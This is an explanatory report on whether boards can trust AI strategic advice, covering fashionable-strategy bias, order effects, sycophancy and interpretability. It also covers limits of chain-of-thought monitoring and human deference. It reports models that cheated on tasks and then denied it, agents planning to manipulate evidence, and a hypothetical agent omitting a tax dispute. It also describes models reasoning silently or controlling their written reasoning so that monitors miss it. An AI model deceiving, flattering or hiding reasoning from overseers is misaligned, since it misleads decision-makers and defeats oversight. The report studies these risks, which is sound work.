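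Each model's ranking in the tournament came from 870 separate answers, with every pair shown in both orders, so many odd answers would have cancelled out. An executive who asks once still gets only one answer, and she cannot detect some faults from a single answer, however carefully she reads it.

### Advice that follows fashion

Suppose a model tells a coffee machine maker to compete through distinctive design rather than low prices, and gives good reasons that mention the company's Italian engineers and loyal customers. The advice looks tailored, but to check, someone would have to ask the same question for a very different company and see whether the advice changes.

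Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina did this on a large scale. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each simulation made a model choose between two sides of a strategic tension. There were seven of these:

- exploring new business or exploiting what the company already does
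- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation or commodification, which means offering something distinctive or competing on cost
- automating work or augmenting workers

The researchers varied the company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the prompt, but on most tensions the models kept choosing the same side, a pattern the researchers call "trendslop". According to the summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, almost all the models preferred differentiation to low cost, augmenting workers to automating their jobs, and the long term to the short term, even where short-term measures might decide whether a company survives. The only tension on which the models differed much was exploring versus exploiting, with ChatGPT leaning towards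 exploring.

The preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced it only modestly. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as being distinctive and cheap. Strategy scholars tend to regard this as risky, because a company that pursues both may do neither well. It is also hard for a reader to spot, because a recommendation to combine the best of both options sounds balanced.

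Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular. The researchers attribute this to training on business writing, where words like "augmentation" have positive associations and "commodification" has negative ones. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, makes a similar argument about models in general, based on their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. Both explanations are plausible, but evidence that models tend to recommend fashionable options does not establish the cause.

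The models' uniform preference for distinctiveness is not necessarily a mistake. Only one company in a market can have the lowest costs, so "be distinctive" may be sound advice for most of the others. The simulations had no correct answers to score the models against. It is more worrying that company details made little difference to the advice, because the unfashionable option must be right for some companies.

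*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a single author's pilot replication, offers some contrary evidence on that point. It covered four of the tensions in 240 runs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving GPT-4o a specific company reversed its recommendation rather than just weakening it, and the new answers were more definite. The pilot is far smaller than the original study, so it is weak grounds for rejecting the original result, but it suggests that the effect of context depends on the model and on how much information the prompt contains.

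A common remedy is to tell the model to argue for the unfashionable side, but in the pilot Claude Sonnet failed to follow such instructions 75% of the time, and GPT-4o 27.5% of the time. An executive who asks for the case for aggressive competition may get a weak argument and conclude that the case itself is weak.

The order in which a question lists the options also affects a model's answer. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which models judged which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. Over 64,800 trials, they picked the set listed first 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. Those questions were trivial, but *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also found strong order effects when models compared job applicants' CVs. Models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were worse. A board's shortlist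 normally contains only good options, so if the strategy team lists Brazil, Mexico and Turkey in that order, Brazil may get an unintended advantage. Unlike a preference for fashionable strategies, this bias is easy to check for, because the team can ask again with the order reversed.

Some biases in AI advice are hard to notice in individual cases. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* reports 26,000 evaluations in which GPT judged identical start-up pitches that differed only in the founder's name. GPT did not systematically give founders from underrepresented minorities lower scores, and it avoided ranking them last, but it was no more likely to rank them first. An investor could not detect this pattern from one ranking, or even ten.

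### Vague questions and flawed instructions

Some faults in AI advice start with the person asking rather than with the model's preferences. In a March 2026 study, Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested how models respond to ambiguous requests and to a manager's mistakes. They wrote 30 business scenarios at the strategic, tactical and operational levels and planted three ambiguities in each task. One task asks for a "highly effective" plan that reviews "all new and under-performing channels", without saying what counts as effective or whether a channel must be both new and under-performing or just one of the two.

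The researchers used requests with four kinds of ambiguity: missing facts about the situation, vague business terms, contradictions between goals and constraints, and wording with two possible readings. Four models, one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, had to identify the ambiguities and ask about them. After a person answered, the model made its recommendation. An automated judge, which the researchers checked against human ratings, scored the recommendations on agreement, practicality, justification and whether they respected the constraints.

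Clarifying the task improved the recommendations at all three levels of decision, with the largest gain in how well they kept to constraints. Some of that gain is almost automatic, because a model can hardly keep to a budget limit that nobody has mentioned. The scores also measure the quality of the written recommendations, not the results for companies that followed them. Still, a model given a vague question may assume one meaning without saying so and answer confidently. The executive who wrote the question will find this hard to notice, because she already knows what she meant.

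Contradictory instructions are one kind of ambiguity, and a sycophantic model may follow them without objecting. Suppose a chief executive asks for a plan to reach 20% of the Brazilian market within a year, with a factory that can supply only 5%. A useful adviser would tell her that the target is impossible, but a sycophantic one would write the plan. Ozturk Birim and colleagues found models of both kinds, and the executive can't tell from a single compliant answer which kind she has. The plan will look much like one for an achievable target, and if she had doubts about the target, she may take the plan's detail as a reason to drop them.

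### When rivals consult the same models

A company could tolerate some of these faults if they affected only its own decisions, but its rivals probably use the same few models. If those models give everyone much the same advice, companies may adopt similar strategies and, if the advice is wrong, make the same mistakes.

Similar strategies can fail even when the advice would be good for any one company. Suppose newcomers to the Brazilian market can share €60 million of profit, and entry costs each of them €20 million. With n equal entrants, each ends up with

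60 ÷ n − 20 million euros.

Suppose a company that enters Brazil alone gains €40 million, three entrants break even, and five lose €8 million each. A model that recommends entry to all five companies may assess the market correctly each time and still give five bad recommendations, because none accounts for the other four entrants.

Companies that consult the same AI model can all be misled at once. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of receiving bad advice, the chance that all five do is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes for each of them, that chance is 30%. An average of 1.5 companies are misled in both cases, but with a shared model the failures happen together, which matters to a bank that has lent to all five or a supplier that sells to them.

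We can only infer how close real markets are to this, but there is good evidence that models resemble one another. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and in the trendslop study seven models mostly chose the same side. In the tournament, the rankings from most GPT-5 versions correlated with one another at between 0.80 and 0.97, while the human experts agreed much less. The tournament result needs careful interpretation because only agreement on mistakes creates the danger, and two forecasters who are both right will also agree.

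The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI models produce more similar work. Kanis and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help made people's writing more creative but also more alike. In their own study, the pros and cons listed by chatbot users were about twice as far from the participants' average as those listed by people working alone. This seems to suggest that chatbot users were less alike, but the average included many people without a chatbot, so the users could have been close to each other and still far from it. Chatbot users' lists also covered more categories, and participants with broader lists tended to be further from the average whether or not their lists were alike.

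Companies also differ in what they tell a model. Csaszar and colleagues expect that as good forecasts become common, the advantage will pass to companies with better private data, better questions and the ability to act faster. If so, rivals with different information could get different advice from the same model. The trendslop result counts against this, because detailed descriptions changed the models' choices only modestly. But those choices were broad, so two coffee machine makers that both follow the advice to be distinctive might do it in quite different ways. And if most of an industry avoids competing on cost because a model advises against it, a company that ignores the advice may have few competitors at the cheap end of the market.

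None of these studies followed competing companies to see whether their strategies converged after they began using AI. The mechanism is credible and the models' shared habits are measurable, but the effect on industries is still a prediction.

### One decision

Suppose the board takes the tournament at face value and treats the model's recommendation to buy the Brazilian manufacturer as 79% likely to be right. If the purchase would gain €100 million when it works and lose €300 million when it fails, the expected result is

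0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 300 = +€16 million.

If the model is right only 70% of the time on decisions like this one, the expected result is a loss of €20 million. The purchase breaks even at 75%, so the board would need to know the model's accuracy on similar acquisitions to within a few points, but it has no estimate that precise.

The figure may be lower than 79% for the proposals a board sees. The tournament's average includes many easy pairs, because the projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926. By the time a proposal reaches a board, other people have usually rejected the weak options, and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. In the tournament's second round, 15% of the pairs finished within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the first, and the models' correlations were slightly lower.

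An average also counts every mistake equally, while a company cares most about the largest. The managers' combined ranking of the tournament's projects was little better than chance, yet their top five picks raised 85% as much money as the actual top five. The best investor ranked the projects much better overall, but his or her top five raised only 50% as much because they left out some of the biggest successes. The largest project alone raised over a third of all the money, so luck with one or two projects could account for much of that difference. Anyone judging an adviser by a handful of large acquisitions would face the same uncertainty.

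A venture fund that screens hundreds of proposals a year can accept some bad advice, because it will make many mistakes with any adviser and a more accurate one should leave it better off over time. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) argues that AI can do strategy, but that the way to get there is repeated, checkable use of this sort, not a chief executive asking a model for the next move.

The coffee machine maker gets one attempt, and a model's average score may hide the weakness that matters to the company. In CEO-Bench, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 83 in scenarios where the company was financially fragile and 39 in those with strongly conflicting signals, such as a market that had suddenly shrunk. Nemotron, the weakest model overall, averaged 63 and 86 respectively. A board choosing between the two by overall score would pick Haiku, but Nemotron would have been the better choice if the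 Brazilian market then collapsed.

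## Why the reasoning behind a recommendation cannot be fully inspected

A board that can't rely on a model's average score might examine the reasoning behind a particular recommendation. Suppose the coffee machine maker's chief executive tells an AI system that he is excited about a Brazilian manufacturer and asks whether to buy it for €100 million. The system uses several agents to research the market, writes some reasoning and recommends the purchase because of growing demand, a strong distribution network and savings on parts.

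Suppose also that the recommendation has three problems nobody at the company knows about. The growth figure comes from an old trade report. One agent found a tax dispute involving the manufacturer and left it out of its summary. The model would have advised against the purchase if the chief executive had not sounded so keen. A diligent director has a month to find these problems.

### Inside the model

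A language model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these lists, using billions of other numbers fixed during training. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the intermediate numbers, called activations, to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

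The model can do all this without producing a list of reasons for the purchase. It writes "buy" because "buy" had a higher probability than "avoid". The supplier's engineers can print every number that contributed to that result. They could tell the director that a particular activation was 0.83 when the model processed the chief executive's question, but usually not what that value meant.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept, but found that AI models represent concepts with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so an observer learns little from neuron 1 alone. From 2023 researchers used other AI models to map these combinations, and the method worked well on an artificially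 simple model. On real models, different teams mapped the same model differently. A combination labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

Even a perfect dictionary of concepts might show the director that something like "excitement" was active alongside "Brazil" and "distribution", but it would not show whether the model would have recommended the purchase without the "excitement". To learn that, someone has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can do this in simple cases. The Russian business magazine Инк reported on one from 2025, in which Anthropic studied the mechanism that makes Claude decline questions it lacks the data to answer. A concept for known information switches that mechanism off. When the researchers activated the concept for something unfamiliar, Claude made up an answer. A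 recommendation to buy a company presumably depends on many such mechanisms at once.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain AI models completely. Anthropic's team used to aim to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

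Translating activations into words has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have contained much of the information. The method can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as an occupation, so it might also reveal that the model had registered the chief executive's enthusiasm. However, the training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not faithful descriptions. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

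Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that neurons were hopelessly tangled. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on the most generous measure. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay in *I Can See Everything*, calls it important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and he doubts that interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, researchers can know much more about what individual units do, but they would still have to trace how those units combined to produce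 a particular recommendation.

The director can't do any of this with a commercial service, because she has no access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has access, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released translators for several popular open models. Even then, she might learn that the model had detected the chief executive's mood, but probably not that his mood determined the answer.

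### The reasoning the model writes

The director can read the model's visible reasoning if the supplier shows all of it rather than a summary. This text helps produce the answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a written calculation can affect the conclusion. But the model's activations also carry information that never appears in the text.

According to the reasoning, Brazilian demand is growing by 9% a year. She looks up current trade data and finds 4%, so she catches the first problem without knowing how the model works. The chief executive's excitement isn't mentioned in the text, which could mean that it had no influence or that the reasoning is unfaithful.

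Researchers test for this by changing the input. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused most of those switches, so faithful reasoning ought to mention it:

faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model changes its answer 100 times after a hint is added to the question, and mentions the hint in 30 of those cases, its stated reasons omitted a probable cause in the other 70. A careful experimenter also repeats the original question several times without the hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

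Anthropic's 2025 research found that Claude could produce plausible but logically wrong arguments in order to agree with a user, as Инк reported. This is close to what the director fears about the chief executive's question. Later work suggests that the risk depends on the task. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and in question answering. They compared models that reason in text with models that reason partly or wholly in numbers. Detection depended less on whether the model reasoned in text than on the monitor's access to the model's internals and on the nature of the task, for example whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. In mathematics it often does, but a competent writer can make a respectable case for or against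 almost any acquisition, so the written case is weak evidence of what drove the recommendation.

Researchers are also trying to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods on three fairly small models. In twelve tasks, the experimenters change the input and have other models read the reasoning written before and after training.

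The director can run a simple version of the experiment by having someone ask the question again in neutral words and then in sceptical ones. If the recommendation keeps changing with the tone, she has found the third problem, whatever reasoning the model gives. But the method only detects influences that somebody thinks to vary. If the model had favoured the manufacturer because its name resembles that of a successful company, nobody would think to change the name.

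### Why models write less of their reasoning down

Visible reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, and in the newest models it covers less of the work. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before release. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could only solve problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of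 the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

We can't infer from 40 minutes of competition mathematics what share of an acquisition decision a model could work out silently. A full valuation has many steps that depend on earlier ones, and a model may still need to write most of them down. But giving extra weight to a project because the boss likes it probably takes very little computation, so a model could have done that silently even before these advances.

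The suppliers report the same trend. OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra through its visible reasoning, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but still considers its reasoning legible and informative.

One suspected cause is the model's design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its architecture so that a model can compute for longer before producing each token of its reasoning. This seems to make models more capable, but it also lets more of the work happen between tokens, where it isn't written out. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed press reports that the design is a looped transformer.

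In November 2026 Wang and co-authors at OpenAI published a study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Инк, summarising the study, lists design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing costs as further causes. If better pretraining is a main cause, unwritten reasoning will be hard to avoid, because better pretraining is also much of what makes a new model worth buying.

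Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers told GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR" in its reasoning. It used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that by the autumn, Astra could alter its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time in OpenAI's tests, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens. AISI found that models still struggle to sustain this control when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

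This second change matters less to the coffee machine maker. The models in these tests were following explicit instructions, but nobody at the company has told its model to hide anything. Wang and co-authors also found that, in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The director should worry more about reasoning that the model could do without writing it down.

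### Explanations on request

If the director asks the model why it recommended the purchase, it will probably give a clear answer within seconds. The model produces this explanation the same way it produced the recommendation, one token at a time, from the preceding text. That text includes the recommendation, so the model can write a good justification for it even if something else led to it. The director may mistake that justification for a first-hand account. If she asks in a new conversation and pastes in the recommendation, the model is in much the same position as a colleague reading it for the first time.

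In the same conversation, the model processes the earlier text again and may recover some of what influenced it. But it can still describe its methods wrongly, even when its answer is correct. In research from 2025, Anthropic examined Claude's internal processing during arithmetic and found that it worked out an approximate answer and an exact one in parallel. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described a different method, according to Инк.

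Models may also deny things they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks on which they could cheat. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The testers could check those denials against a record of what the models had done, but the director has no similar record of how much weight the model gave to the chief executive's mood.

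If she asks whether his excitement influenced the recommendation, the model may say no. If it is sycophantic and she sounds suspicious, it may apologise and say yes. She can't learn much from either answer, because the model might have given it whether or not it was true. She would learn more by asking the original question again in neutral words.

An explanation written after the fact can still contain a good argument, which the reader can judge on its merits, but it can also make the reader's review less independent. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the research organisation SaferAI of how AI companies review code written by AI agents. The agent submits its own account of what it did and why along with the code, and the reviewer tends to accept the stated intention. The analysis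 looked at where such a process could fail and did not count failures. A board paper that opens with the AI's own summary of its reasons has the same weakness. Experiments have directly tested the separate question of whether explanations improve people's decisions.

### More text than anyone can read

So far the director has found the old growth figure and perhaps the effect of the chief executive's tone. The tax dispute is different because an agent's record contains it in plain language, so she only has to find it.

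Suppose the agents produced 100 million tokens, or around 75 million words, of notes, searches and drafts while researching Brazil. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take her 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, but she has only a month.

She could read a sample, but sampling is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the record has 100,000 pages and she reads a random 1% of them, she has about an 87% chance of seeing an error that appears on 200 pages. If only one page mentions the tax dispute, her chance of seeing it is 1%.

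Starting from the conclusion works better for some problems. She can search the record for the 9% figure and find the trade report it came from, along with its date. But the final recommendation doesn't mention the tax dispute, so nothing in it would lead her to the right page. A search for "tax" would probably return thousands of results about import duties.

AI companies have the same difficulty, even with far more staff and better tools. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand records, so people see about 0.0001% of the total or less. Because the monitors and other AI models filter the records first, Anthropic doesn't necessarily miss everything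 else, but people mostly see what an AI system has selected for them.

Even investigators with a specific question can struggle to work out what AI systems did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was one of three people who independently investigated an incident in which about 12,000 AI agents coordinated faster than people could follow. He said there was too much material to make sense of without AI, according to Инк.

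The director, too, can ask a second model to search the record for anything that might count against the purchase. This is probably her best chance of finding the tax dispute, and if the model points to a page, she can read it herself. If it finds nothing, she is relying on a system whose reasoning she can't fully inspect either. The second model may also have missed the page for the same reason as the first, since models tend to share errors.

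### What partly faithful reasoning is worth

Visible reasoning is still useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by about forty researchers, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does, but they recommend investing in it alongside other methods. The agents in the incident that Greenblatt investigated left traces of deception in their notes, including plans to manipulate evidence. Инк reports that Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company, compared this to malware that announces it is malware.

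The same is true of ordinary business mistakes. The director found the wrong growth figure because the model wrote it down. If the reasoning had included a sentence such as "the chief executive clearly wants this deal, so I will focus on the benefits", she would have found that problem in a minute too.

The difficulty is how much to conclude when the reasoning looks fine. Suppose, for illustration, that she initially sees a 30% chance that the chief executive's excitement tipped the recommendation. Suppose also that the model's reasoning would admit it in 40% of such cases, and would never mention it otherwise. If she reads the reasoning and finds no mention, the chance falls to

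(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

She has learned something, but not enough to rule it out. If a newer model's reasoning would mention it in only 10% of such cases, the chance falls only to 28%, and she has learned almost nothing about this problem from reading the reasoning. A mention would be as informative as before, but she would rarely see one. The danger is that the newer model's reasoning may also look cleaner, because it leaves out more of what influenced the answer.

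A company has some choice over how easily it can monitor a model's reasoning. Earlier OpenAI research, which Инк also describes, found that a relatively small model that writes long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. The extra cost is serious for a business that answers millions of customer questions a day, but it would be trivial for a company deciding whether to spend €100 million on a manufacturer. That company could also run both models and see whether they disagree.

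## When executives defer to advice they cannot check

After a month of checking, the director still can't rule out that the chief executive's enthusiasm swayed the recommendation, and the board has to vote anyway. In experiments, people who can't judge advice both follow bad advice and reject good advice. Which mistake should worry a company more depends on how often the adviser is right and how much harm each mistake does.

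### The Nvidia forecasts

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), published by Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price and wrote down a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards everyone made a second forecast.

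The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

Because the assignment was random, consulting ChatGPT rather than colleagues probably did make the executives more optimistic. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price, so the 300 forecasts are far from 300 independent tests. If the price had ended the month high enough, the same $5.11 shift would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate than the discussion groups. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data.

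Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several causes. ChatGPT may have assumed that the past rise would continue, its detailed answers may have impressed the executives, and people in a group may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. All are plausible, but the experiment did not separate their effects. The researchers also recommend combining AI with discussion among colleagues, which neither group did.

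### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people can tell good advice from bad by controlling which they received. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

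In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

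Participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the AI's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning.

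The 79.8% overstates how much people surrendered. Many would have given the same wrong answer without the advice, and some may have thought about the puzzle and made the usual mistake. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the two figures come from randomly assigned groups.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average self-rating of 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those working alone. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. This could matter in a boardroom, where "we don't know" may be the right answer about Brazil and a reason to start with a distributor instead of a €100 million purchase.

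Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic, yet most people who received wrong answers to puzzles like it still accepted them. A board has no such check for an acquisition, so it might do worse, but it also has far more at stake. The third experiment tested whether stakes help by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them at once whether they were right. These participants overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

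Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so their results can't show which one helped. An executive considering an acquisition has the incentive but may wait five years for the feedback. If the improvement came mostly from the feedback, high stakes alone may not make executives much better at spotting bad advice.

Even so, deferring to the chatbot was not foolish. If a chatbot is right with probability a and people treat it as they did in the first experiment, their expected score is

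0.710a + 0.315(1 − a).

When a is above about 36%, this exceeds the 45.8% that people scored alone. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could therefore have raised the average score, because people were so often wrong without it. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

### Whether explanations help

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people can use an AI's explanations to decide which of its answers to accept. It used science and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished secondary school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus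 for judging correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Visible reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the visible reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones, so their judgements improved. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The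 7-point advantage of seeing both sides could easily be chance too. It is clearer that no kind of explanation made people good at this task, since the best groups judged 60% of the answers correctly and guessing would give 50%.

More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the visible reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards to justify the answer, so it could not show how the first model had worked. When people found the visible reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. If the director feels she understands the case for Brazil after reading it, she should not take that as evidence that the case is right.

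Other studies also found little benefit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested recommendations that came with a prediction of what would happen, much as a board paper might forecast a 12% return. People followed more of the correct recommendations but overrode fewer of the wrong ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the on-screen display of an AI agent's work to show reviewers the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

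### Rejecting good advice

An explanation can also lead people to reject advice they should have taken. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a fashion company whose employees decide how many products to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning system that employees could not easily interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

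When the employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the system they could not interpret and performed better with it. DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company to find out why. When the simple formula produced a surprising number, employees made up a story about what had gone wrong and overruled the formula. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting" because the employees thought they understood the process better than they did. According to Brown, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

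The comparison does not isolate the effect of understanding an algorithm, because the two systems used different data and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning one. They might have trusted it for that reason even if they had understood it perfectly. Still, the interviews support the idea that partial understanding can be worse than none, because it lets people raise objections when they cannot judge whether those objections are sound.

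Rejecting good advice is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people mostly kept that answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In four of the datasets, some people also received explanations, but these did not consistently make them better at telling good advice from bad.

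Evidence from workplaces is similar. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a study of managers at the fashion retailer Zara who received recommended prices from a computer system. Most overrode the system more often when they had too many recommendations to check, rather than deferring to it. After Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues find that human interventions in algorithmic pricing can reduce a firm's profits, although the quality of the interventions varies widely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier research and concludes that people are typically wrong about when to override an algorithm.

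Some people override algorithms well. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child abuse hotline staff who used a tool that scored the risk in each case. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They presumably had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithms and that some of them outperform the algorithms' recommendations.

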